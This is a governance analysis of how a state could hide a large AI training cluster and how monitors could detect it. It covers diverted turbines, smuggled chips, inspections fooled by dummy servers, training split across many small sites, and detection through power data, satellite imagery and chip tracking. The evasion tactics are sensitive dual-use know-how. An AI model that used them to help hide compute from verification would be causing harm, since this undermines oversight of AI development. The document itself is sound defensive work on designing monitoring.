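In a well-documented diversion of power equipment, four gas turbines from Siemens, the German engineering company, were delivered to Crimea despite sanctions. The EU had barred European companies from supplying energy technology to the peninsula after Russia annexed it from Ukraine in 2014. The ban didn't cover Taman, on the Russian mainland about 10 miles from Crimea, and Siemens sold the turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a plant there. Fox Business' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*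 notes that Technopromexport was building two power plants in Crimea.

The contract allowed installation only at Taman, according to Bushuev's *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair* (2017). Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea* reports that the customer also promised several times in writing that the turbines would not go to Crimea.

In mid-2015, well before the move, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that the Taman order was a ploy. The order also looked too big for its declared purpose. *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious Crimea turbines* (2017), a critical account from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, compares 940 MW of turbines with plans for a 660 MW plant, later cut to 450 MW. The turbines had already arrived by September 2016, when construction at Taman was on hold. Siemens told Bushuev that it saw the first reliable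 signs of a breach that month and stopped all further deliveries.

Journalists and local observers, rather than inspectors, exposed the move. A photograph of two units at the port of Sevastopol appeared on social media on 29 June 2017, according to Euromaidan Press' *Powering the Anschluss. How Siemens turbines ended up in Crimea despite sanctions*. Reuters published its first report six days later, citing three sources who knew about the delivery. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two more Siemens turbines delivered to occupied Crimea by same company*, an analyst then linked that shipment to one at Feodosia, another Crimean port, because the same carrier appeared to have carried both.

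The contract did little to help Siemens recover the turbines. A Moscow court refused to impound them, and in December 2017 it rejected Siemens' demand for their return. But the court also refused to cancel the clauses that prohibited their use in Crimea, according to Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn’t have to give back the four* (2017). The restriction therefore remained valid, though no Russian court would enforce it. TASS's *Russian Supreme Court turns down Siemens’ appeal against court rulings* reports that the Supreme Court rejected Siemens' appeal, which ended that legal route.

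Refusing service had more effect. Siemens said it would not help install or start the turbines, and Reuters' *Russia will struggle to turn on Siemens turbines in sanctions-bound Crimea* (2017) found no case of a Russian company starting one without the manufacturer. Interavtomatika, which Siemens partly owned, had been due to help but promised in writing to stop. Most of the ten specialists Reuters interviewed still thought the job was possible.

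They were right. Russia completed a successful test in June 2018, about a year after the turbines reached Crimea (The Moscow Times, *Russia test fires sanctions busting Crimea turbine*, 2018). The first units began supplying the market that October, after several delays reported by The Moscow Times (2018). Both plants reached full capacity in March 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Putin, in Crimea for Annexation Anniversary, Launches Power Stations*, 2019). Siemens' refusal may have caused only part of the 20-month wait, because the plants were still under construction when the turbines arrived.

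The EU sanctioned Technopromexport, Interavtomatika and three Russian individuals, according to Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert*. German prosecutors later charged five people over the sale, and a Hamburg court tried two former Siemens executives. SAT.1 REGIONAL's *Freispruch in Prozess um Turbinen-Lieferung auf die Krim* (2026) reports that the court acquitted two defendants in January 2026 because it was not convinced that they had broken the embargo intentionally. The verdict was not yet final. A monitor shouldn't have to prove what the seller knew, and could treat the missing turbines as a violation by the state that moved them.

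### Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips

There is much more evidence about AI chip diversion, because American export controls made many shipments to China illegal and gave prosecutors and reporters a reason to look for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and enough for more than six of the 100,000-chip clusters.

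Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations involving chips that had left lawful supply chains. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the 282,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for make up the Megaspeed figure. If none of them went to China and only half the Supermicro servers did, which Epoch considers possible, the total from all the known cases would fall to about 100,000.

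The detection rate for smuggling is even less certain. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10–80% and an endnote gives 10–60%, both with a median of about 25%. Epoch bases its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. If the known cases involved 200,000 H100-equivalents, a 10% detection rate would imply a total of 2 million, and an 80% rate would imply 250,000.

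For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high figures give 1.8 million. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, Epoch reached a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

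Epoch then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion cases. Averaging made the combined range narrower than either range alone, but that precision is only justified if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, and some press reports contributed to both. Estimates from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk are fairly close to Epoch's, but ChinaTalk built on the Center's work and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

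The chips' intended destinations were sometimes much less secret. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation of planning documents for 39 data centers in western China, whose developers planned to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 70% of the capacity was for one complex that would need nearly 100 MW at the H100's 1.2 kW per chip. The documents didn't explain where the chips would come from. Selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so the developers had less reason for secrecy than a state breaking an agreement would.

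### What a single end-use check can miss

An end-use check can fail to show that the goods have already gone. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that three people used a Southeast Asian company to send American servers to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer audited the company's stock, and the US Commerce Department later inspected it, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas of servers that had already left.

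The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one defendant has pleaded guilty. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, while the third defendant remains a fugitive. The company is not a defendant and denies knowing about the operation.

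Power records might have exposed the problem without anyone inspecting the servers. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch, alleges that the Southeast Asian company couldn't store or use all the servers it was buying. Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in the case, which would need roughly 96 MW even if each used no more power than an H100. A seller could have asked where the company would get that much electricity.

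An inspection can also happen too early, before the equipment is moved. The Information reported that smugglers had built working data centers, waited for inspectors to approve them and then dismantled them. Its six sources were unnamed, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such schemes and called them "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Even if the report is wrong, a successful inspection shows only that the equipment was there on the day of the visit.

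### Chips and transformers on the road

An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so a van can carry two of them, which is enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips. Each power transformer in the example contains about 100 tons of steel by Yao and Dvorkin's coefficients. That is far too heavy for an ordinary truck, so the haulier needs a special trailer, a check of bridges on the route and usually a road permit. The monitor should ask why if somebody requests a second permit for a transformer that has already reached its declared site.

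Smaller equipment is much easier to move. An ordinary truck can carry a 2.5 MVA distribution transformer, which weighs roughly 6 tonnes, or a chiller with 300 tons of cooling capacity, which weighs perhaps 10 tonnes. Road permits also have limited value if the suspected government issues them, and a barge may avoid the roads altogether. The Siemens turbines went to Crimea by water.

Chips and transformers have serial numbers, but somebody can move a label to another unit. A large transformer is easier to identify by testing. Manufacturers often measure how its windings respond to a range of electrical frequencies, and engineers repeat the test after delivery to look for transport damage. Inspectors could use the same measurements to check that a transformer is the one the factory sold. For servers, they could at least ask the owner to switch on a random sample, which would expose non-working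 replicas.

Withholding the manufacturer's engineers delayed the turbines, but it would probably be less effective against transformers. Utility staff and independent contractors routinely commission ordinary transformers, whereas a large gas turbine depends on specialized control software. Solid-state transformers may be more like turbines because they also need software to run.

### Watching the gap between delivery and start-up

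Siemens told the Moscow court that recovering its turbines after installation would be "difficult if not impossible", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea*. A power transformer is also hard to remove once it is running, since workers have to disconnect it, usually drain its oil and lift it off its foundation. Checks are therefore most useful between delivery and start-up. At Taman, inspectors visiting every three months would have seen the turbines beside a stalled construction site at least three times before the turbines were moved.

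Random visits also work better when they are spread across many projects than when they are all at one. If two of the 48 distribution transformers at a project are missing, inspectors have to check 37 for a 95% chance of finding a gap. A country adding 10 GW a year installs about 4,000 of these transformers at its data centers. If 48 of those are missing, checking about 240 chosen at random nationwide gives the same 95% chance. If 3% of the records are wrong for innocent reasons, those checks will also turn up about seven harmless gaps, so inspectors need time to follow up on each one.

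Location trackers would suit power transformers better than small equipment. If the country tagged all 750 power transformers it adds each year and 2% of the trackers failed, inspectors would have 15 failures to investigate. The same failure rate among the distribution transformers that the United States replaces each year would produce at least 30,000 failures. A tracker shows only its own location, so it needs a seal that breaks if someone removes the tracker, and inspectors should visit some units whose trackers appear to be working.

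Owners should also have to report any resale before the unit moves, including sales between related companies. One Technopromexport company had sold the turbines to another with almost the same name, according to Euromaidan Press. An agreement could also give the manufacturer the right to buy back equipment from abandoned projects. Siemens offered to buy back the turbines and cancel the contract, which should have appealed to a buyer whose plant had stalled. During a shortage, however, an honest owner may refuse such an offer because another buyer will pay more.

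Manufacturers can monitor some chillers, UPS units and large transformers remotely for maintenance. The same connection could show whether a unit was running and how much load it carried, but an evader would disconnect it. A unit that stops sending data might be at a hidden site or in a storage yard, so someone would still have to find it. Utilities may also refuse to give foreign manufacturers permanent access to their equipment.

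After the Crimea affair, Siemens decided to ship power generation equipment to state-controlled Russian customers only after confirming that the declared site was ready. Siemens staff would then control delivery and install the equipment on its foundation. Under that rule, the company would not have shipped the turbines to Taman while construction there was stalled. The same checks should be practical for 750 power transformers a year, but they work only if the evader doesn't control the manufacturer.

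## Spreading capacity across many small sites

A state can avoid ordering power transformers, the easiest purchases to trace, by dividing its 100,000 H100s among sites small enough to run on distribution transformers. It then has to train one model across sites that are far apart and keep all of them secret.

### What a 6 MW site buys

A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, or about 250 amperes at 13,800 volts. That is roughly half of what a local medium-voltage utility circuit typically carries. The table uses the same unit sizes as before and leaves out duplicate feeds.

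| Item | One 120 MW site | One 6 MW site | Twenty 6 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 3 large line-ups | 1 small line-up | 20 small line-ups |
| Distribution transformer | 48 | 3 | 60 |
| UPS | About 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Backup generator | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Air-cooled chiller | About 95 | 5 | 100 |

The total purchase hardly changes, except that it no longer includes the three most traceable items. The United States replaces an estimated 1.5 to 2 million distribution transformers a year, so 60 would be at most 0.004% of them. That comparison is a little unfair because most of those are small pole-top units. The example country, which adds 10 GW of data centers a year, installs about 4,000 transformers of the 2.5 MVA size in them, and 60 is 1.5% of that. Factories, hospitals and apartment blocks also buy this size, so the real share is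 probably well below 1%. A national material balance could not detect a purchase that small.

The utility still learns about each site, because a new 6 MW customer is large for a local circuit and an engineer has to check that the circuit can carry the load. But requests in twenty districts may reach twenty different engineers. If a local substation has no spare capacity, the utility may also have to buy a power transformer. That order would be in the utility's name, for a substation serving thousands of ordinary customers, so a monitor would have little reason to connect it to a hidden cluster.

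Some sites might need no new power connection. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, each of which has enough power for one 5,000-chip site.

### How separate sites train one model

Chips in an ordinary training run combine their results after every step, so they need extremely fast links. Low-communication training lets each site work alone for a while. All the sites start with the same copy of the model, and each trains on its own share of the data for perhaps 30 or 100 steps. Each site then calculates how far every parameter has moved, and the sites average these changes and update the shared model:

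*new parameters = old parameters + step size × average change across sites*

Each round of training starts from the parameters produced by the previous round. Sites that synchronize every 100 steps exchange data a hundredth as often as sites that synchronize at every step. They can reduce traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and carrying the rest over to later rounds. The best-known version of this method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

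The copies drift apart between rounds, so averaging them produces a less accurate update than ordinary training would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for communicating less.

### From an illustration to real runs

Scher and Thiergart supposed that splitting the cluster among 20 sites made training 30% more expensive, and concluded that a state could easily afford it. If the state made up the loss by buying more chips, the extra 30% would cost about $900 million. The 30% figure was only an illustration, but it can now be compared with some real training runs.

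| Run | Sites | Chips | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 | 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Google's DiLoCo run (2026) | 4 US regions | Not given | 12 billion | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 | At least 160 B200s at full size | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| The 20-site case | 20 | 100,000 H100s | Any current size | 10²⁶ in about 12 days, before losses |

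*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to this approach, a language model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. The project rewarded them for contributing computing power, and an average of 17 sites contributed to each round. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models used different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up the training.

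The run used as many sites as Scher and Thiergart's example, but each had only about eight chips instead of 5,000. Eight B200s still slightly exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register. The whole run used about half the computation at which the draft's ban begins.

Google's run used faster connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links ran at 2–5 gigabits per second and that existing connections between data centers can provide this. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to stop a state with 20 proper data centers.

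### How much efficiency the sites lose

Chips at separate sites lose some time waiting for data. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds may be optimistic for the link speeds they give, which are 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At the paper's compression settings, each site's update is about 2 GB, and downloading the other 19 sites' updates at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The real links were probably faster, or the limits applied to each chip rather than to each site.

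Training across many sites also makes less progress with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses an earlier study to estimate that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 20 sites need about 1.8 times as much computation as one. At that rate, a penalty of 30% more computation is enough for only about four sites.

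Google's results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares training split across eight separate groups of chips with ordinary training, and finds similar test scores for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In Douillard's summary, the average score is 64.1% for split training and 64.4% for ordinary training. But test scores rise slowly with computation, so a small difference in scores can mean a larger loss of efficiency.

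*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is more pessimistic, estimating that distributed training over a 100-megabit-per-second connection costs about three times as much as centralized training. But it assumes sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, where limited memory restricts the model's size. A site with 5,000 H100s can hold a complete copy of any current model. The estimate also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Twenty sites would need only slightly more copies, so the main uncertainty is how the method behaves with much larger models. Earlier experiments suggest that the penalty for distributing training shrinks as models grow.

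For a state that already has the chips, the exact penalty hardly matters. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A 30% penalty extends that to 15 days, an 80% penalty to 21 days and a threefold slowdown to 35 days. To finish in 12 days despite an 80% penalty, the state would need 36 sites and 108 distribution transformers, which would give a monitor more to find.

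### What nobody has shown yet

Epoch AI's December 2025 review found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, finished a few months later, is still roughly that far behind. The computation used in the largest internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough hardware this decade.

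That doubt doesn't apply to a state with 100,000 hidden chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A covert state project would have a budget more like a large cloud company's, but it might have to link its sites with connections more like the internet connections those communities use.

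Cloud companies have shown that frontier training can extend beyond one building. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio will use about 1 GW and links hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW run across 23 sites is technically feasible with 4,800 km of fibre. Both designs depend on dedicated high-speed networks, and even these can't remove the delays caused by distance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*. No one has published a frontier-scale run that used low-communication training between distant sites.

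There is also less evidence about later stages of training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes performance after fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model useful for particular tasks, as underexplored. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64% on a test of school mathematics, against 79% for K2-Chat, a similar-sized model trained in one cluster. On a harder mathematics test, Covenant-72B scored 26% and K2-Chat 19%.

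None of these gaps looks like a fundamental obstacle, and a monitor would be taking a large risk by assuming the method would fail at frontier scale.

### The chance of finding at least one site

If each of twenty sites has a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The monitor therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

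Whether splitting the cluster helps the evader depends on how visible a single large site would be. The table gives the chance of discovery for each small site at which twenty of them are as risky as one large site.

| Chance of finding one 120 MW site | Equivalent chance for each of twenty small sites |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 64% | 5% |
| 80% | 7.7% |
| 95% | 13.9% |

Nobody has measured how likely large or small sites are to be discovered. If satellites and power records would almost certainly reveal a large site, the evader is better off splitting it up, even if each small site has a 10% chance of discovery. Splitting it into twenty small sites might be a mistake if the large site could stay hidden inside a converted smelter.

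Spreading chips across many sites also limits how much the evader loses when one is found. If each of 20 equal sites has an independent 5% chance of being found, the monitor finds one on average, which contains only 5% of the chips. The other sites can keep training. In Google's simulations of frequent chip failures, eight groups of chips kept doing useful work at 88% of capacity because the others didn't wait when one stopped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites rather than visits to one at a time.

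### When the sites have something in common

Real sites wouldn't be independent. One contractor might install the switchgear at all of them, one front company might buy the chillers, and one team might travel between them to repair servers. A mistake by any of them could expose every site at once.

A shared supplier doesn't necessarily raise the chance that a monitor finds at least one of twenty sites. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of being found, made up of a 3% chance that the supplier exposes all twenty and about a 2% chance that the site is found on its own. The monitor then has a 36% chance of finding at least one site, compared with 64% if the sites were independent. But it also has a 3% chance of finding all twenty through the supplier, which would practically never happen with independent sites.

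A shared supplier matters more once inspectors have found one site, because they can follow the connection to others. If finding one site gives them a 50% chance of tracing each of the rest, the average number found rises from one to about seven. The evader could use different suppliers, designs and staff for each site, but then many more people would know that something secret was going on.

A single site could reveal a lot about the others. Investigators can use the transformers' nameplates to find sales records, which may show other purchases by the same buyer or to the same specification. Chip serial numbers may identify a batch, and the rest of that batch is probably at the other sites. Staff may have worked at several sites or trained with people who did. The training software has to combine results from every site, so its records may show how many there are.

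*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that inspectors might not be able to prove that a small site belonged to a larger run. Under the MIRI draft they wouldn't need to, because 5,000 undeclared H100s are a violation on their own. They would still have to choose between closing the site at once and watching it to find the others, and they couldn't watch for long if the whole run took three weeks.

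### Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

The best evidence about hiding many small computing sites comes from bitcoin miners. In May 2021, China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and several provinces closed mines within weeks. A nationwide ban followed in September. Before the crackdown, China had about 46% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance.

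The Cambridge estimates use data from several mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. The pools shared the approximate locations of their members' internet addresses. China's measured share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22% in September and was still about 21% in January 2022. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers thought that many had probably continued in secret, using foreign internet addresses to hide their locations.

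A second measure suggests that most of them did stop at first. Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total computing rate from how quickly miners worldwide add blocks to its public ledger. The computing rate fell by about half between May and early July 2021, roughly as much as it would have if nearly all Chinese mining had shut down.

In January 2022, 21% of the network was about 40 exahashes per second. At 50 joules per trillion guesses, typical of machines at the time, that would take about 2 GW, enough to power 16 hidden clusters of 120 MW each. The true figure could be much lower, because the pools that shared data covered only part of the network and some foreign miners may have appeared to be in China. But covert mining continued, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that one industry estimate put China's share at 14%.

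Some cryptocurrency miners split up their operations to avoid detection, as a state might. One told CNBC in 2021 that he had spread his machines across several sites so that none would stand out on the grid.

The authorities looked for miners in both electricity and internet records. Jiangsu province's telecoms regulator reported in 2021 that it had found about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public bodies and state-owned companies. The mining used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day in total, or an average of 2.4 kW per address, which is less than one modern mining machine uses. The regulator could find such small operations because mining machines have to contact a pool, and many pools have known addresses. A hidden training run would be harder to find this way because it has no reason to contact a public service.

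### Malaysia's stolen electricity

In Malaysia, cryptocurrency mining is legal, but many miners steal electricity by bypassing the meter. The energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal miners at 13,827 premises. The average loss of around 333,000 ringgit per premises would pay for a 76 kW load for a year at half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, so a typical illegal mine was probably far smaller than a 6 MW data center.

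Tenaga compares the electricity that leaves a local substation with the amount recorded by customers' meters. If the gap is larger than normal losses, somebody on that circuit is probably stealing power. Police and inspectors then narrow the search with drones that detect heat and handheld sensors that detect heavy power use.

The comparison works because the miners don't pay for their electricity. If a hidden AI site had an ordinary meter and paid its bills, the two totals would agree, and the utility would have no reason to investigate. Malaysia's count includes only the mines that Tenaga found, so it can't be used to calculate what share of mines are discovered.

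### Hunting miners and hiding a state's own sites

Both governments were searching their own territory, with access to utility records and police who could enter buildings. China also had state-owned grid companies. If gigawatts of mining survived there, a foreign monitor with less access should expect to miss some 6 MW sites.

These cases are much weaker evidence about a state that is hiding its own sites, because the utility and the police would then be helping to conceal them. The nearest example is in Fuzhou, a city in China's Jiangxi province. Its Communist Party chief, Xiao Yi, supported a company with more than 160,000 mining machines, which used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. According to Chinese state media, Xiao had officials falsify statistics and change how they classified the electricity use. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for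 bribery and abuse of power. One city official disguised a very large load in the records for years, and a national government could presumably do more.

Mining also differs from training in that miners work independently, so finding one reveals little about the others. Because the bitcoin network's total computing rate is public, researchers could tell that much of China's mining had stopped, but there is no comparable public total for covert AI training.

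### Lower reporting thresholds

A register of grid connections above 50 MW would miss all twenty sites. Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would include them, along with many innocent customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that a 5 MW rule for data centers alone would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. Most of the sites would contain no AI chips. The rule would also have to cover factories and cold stores, since a hidden site might be registered as one.

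Suppose the example country has 10,000 connections between 5 and 50 MW. Visiting each one every three months would take 40,000 visits a year, compared with fewer than 200 for large American crypto mines. The monitor would have to choose which sites to visit by comparing electricity use, equipment orders and each customer's stated business.

The screening doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent connections and catches a quarter of twenty hidden sites, it produces about 100 false leads and five real ones, and a few teams could visit them all. The chance of flagging at least one hidden site is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Even if screening caught one hidden site in ten, the chance would be 88%. Using many sites gives the monitor many chances to find one, as long as the same disguise doesn't fool the screening at every site.

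The evader could respond by using smaller sites. At 1 MW each, the cluster would need 120 sites with about 830 H100s apiece, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover supermarkets and office buildings. If that added 100,000 connections, the same screening would produce another 1,000 false leads. Lowering the threshold also gives the monitor information about more private businesses. Scher and Thiergart are particularly concerned about a future where people could train dangerous models on pooled gaming computers, because monitoring those would mean intruding on private homes. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather that many machines.

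Screening for combinations of orders reduces false alarms without lowering the threshold. Screening distribution transformer orders alone would produce 15,000 to 20,000 false leads a year in the United States. If the monitor also required a matching delivery of chillers, and only 1% of the falsely flagged buyers had one, 150 to 200 would remain. The actual number would be higher because hospitals and factories often buy both. The monitor could then look for the same combination, such as three transformers and five chillers, at several unrelated addresses.

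The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is already low enough for chips, but sites that break it are hard to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines sites that stay just under 16. It recommends a second limit based on the chips' total memory, which by its estimate would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about 50%. According to the paper, the limit would place little burden on honest users, since ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay below it.

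Banks face a similar problem when customers split a large payment into several small ones to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report large computing jobs to a central body under anonymous identifiers. The body could then recognize one training run divided among several accounts or companies. Seferis and Fist aim to slow violators enough that training a model takes three years or more instead of months.

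The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training and that they all cooperate. A state with its own chips in its own buildings wouldn't be a customer of any of these companies. Equipment sellers could still use the same approach by adding up orders from each buyer and its related companies over several years, then comparing the total with a threshold.

### Watching the links between sites

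Twenty sites that train together have to exchange data, so a monitor might try to find them through their internet traffic. The MIRI draft already treats such sites as one set of chips, which makes the arrangement illegal but does not help a monitor detect it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against both states and private groups, because encryption hides the content and the volume can be too small to stand out. It also rejects nationwide limits on connection speed, which would impose an extreme burden on everyone else.

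Limits are more practical at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves while restricting their outside connection to what they need to answer users in text. That would make it hard for a declared data center to join a hidden training run. Better compression weakens this safeguard because it narrows the gap between how much data training needs and how much answers need. Inspectors would have to lower the limit as training methods improved, and the limit wouldn't affect chips they didn't know existed.

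Traffic records become much more useful once inspectors have found one hidden site. Inspectors can then check where that building has been sending data every few minutes, rather than search a whole country's encrypted traffic for signs of training. The data might be going to a server that relays it for all the sites, which would give inspectors another place to visit. But a state-owned telecoms company would probably hold the records, and it could refuse to hand them over.

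## What chip records, satellites, power data and staff still reveal

An evader that buys early, converts old sites and splits its orders may leave almost nothing useful in the equipment records. But the hidden cluster still contains chips that somebody made and sold. It also occupies buildings, gives off heat and depends on people who know at least partly what it is.

### Chip records

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into finding data centers, for four reasons. Distributed training lets many data centers act as one, so a list of large sites could miss a large cluster. Covert data centers may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would limit, since electrical transformers can't train AI models. Finally, very few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic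 chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. By contrast, the SemiAnalysis database of data center equipment covers more than 550 suppliers.

To track chips, a monitor first has to establish where each one is, from declarations and inspectors' counts or by following it from the factory, and then make sure it stays there. Inspectors can use cameras for this at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a different place.

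Chip tracking works much better for future chips than for existing ones. Epoch AI's ownership data covers 20.2 million AI chips, so a 1% error would be 202,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Smugglers have relabelled shipments of AI servers as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. A search for buildings might find chips that can't be traced through paperwork.

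Scher and Thiergart want monitors to both track chips and search for hidden sites, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. The two methods also complement each other. If chip records showed that at most 20,000 chips were missing, search teams could stop looking for a hidden cluster of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if controls on new chips hold, monitors only need to find the hidden sites that exist when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden sites later.

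### Counting fans in satellite images

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in a row along one side, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation stands nearby, although in China it is often inside a separate building, with only the cables showing.

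The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers use. Epoch counts the units and their fans, measures the fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

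Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could range from half to twice the model's figure. The errors Epoch has seen in practice are smaller, and it expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4. The estimates also depend on Epoch identifying the equipment correctly. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

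With an error factor of 1.4, a satellite estimate for a hidden cluster with 100 MW of computers would fall between about 71 and 140 MW, which is easily good enough to justify sending inspectors. The estimate is much less useful at a declared campus with 333 MW of computers, where the same error gives a range of 238 to 466 MW. An extra 100 MW would go unnoticed within that range, so satellite images can't replace inspectors' meters.

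An evader can also avoid adding some of the three features. A covert cluster can do without generators, and a converted smelter already has a substation, so the cooling units would be the only new feature. Even those aren't always visible, since Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a cluster of older chips could still use them.

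Finding the right place to look is another problem. Epoch often starts with a news report, a permit or a company announcement, none of which a covert project would provide. It has also found sites by searching a county for newly cleared land in cheap, low-resolution images, then buying sharper ones. That should work for a new building, but converting an existing building doesn't require clearing land.

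Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 45% of AI computing capacity as of November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. This is much more than the 15% of AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. Epoch warns that the catalogue could be missing many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

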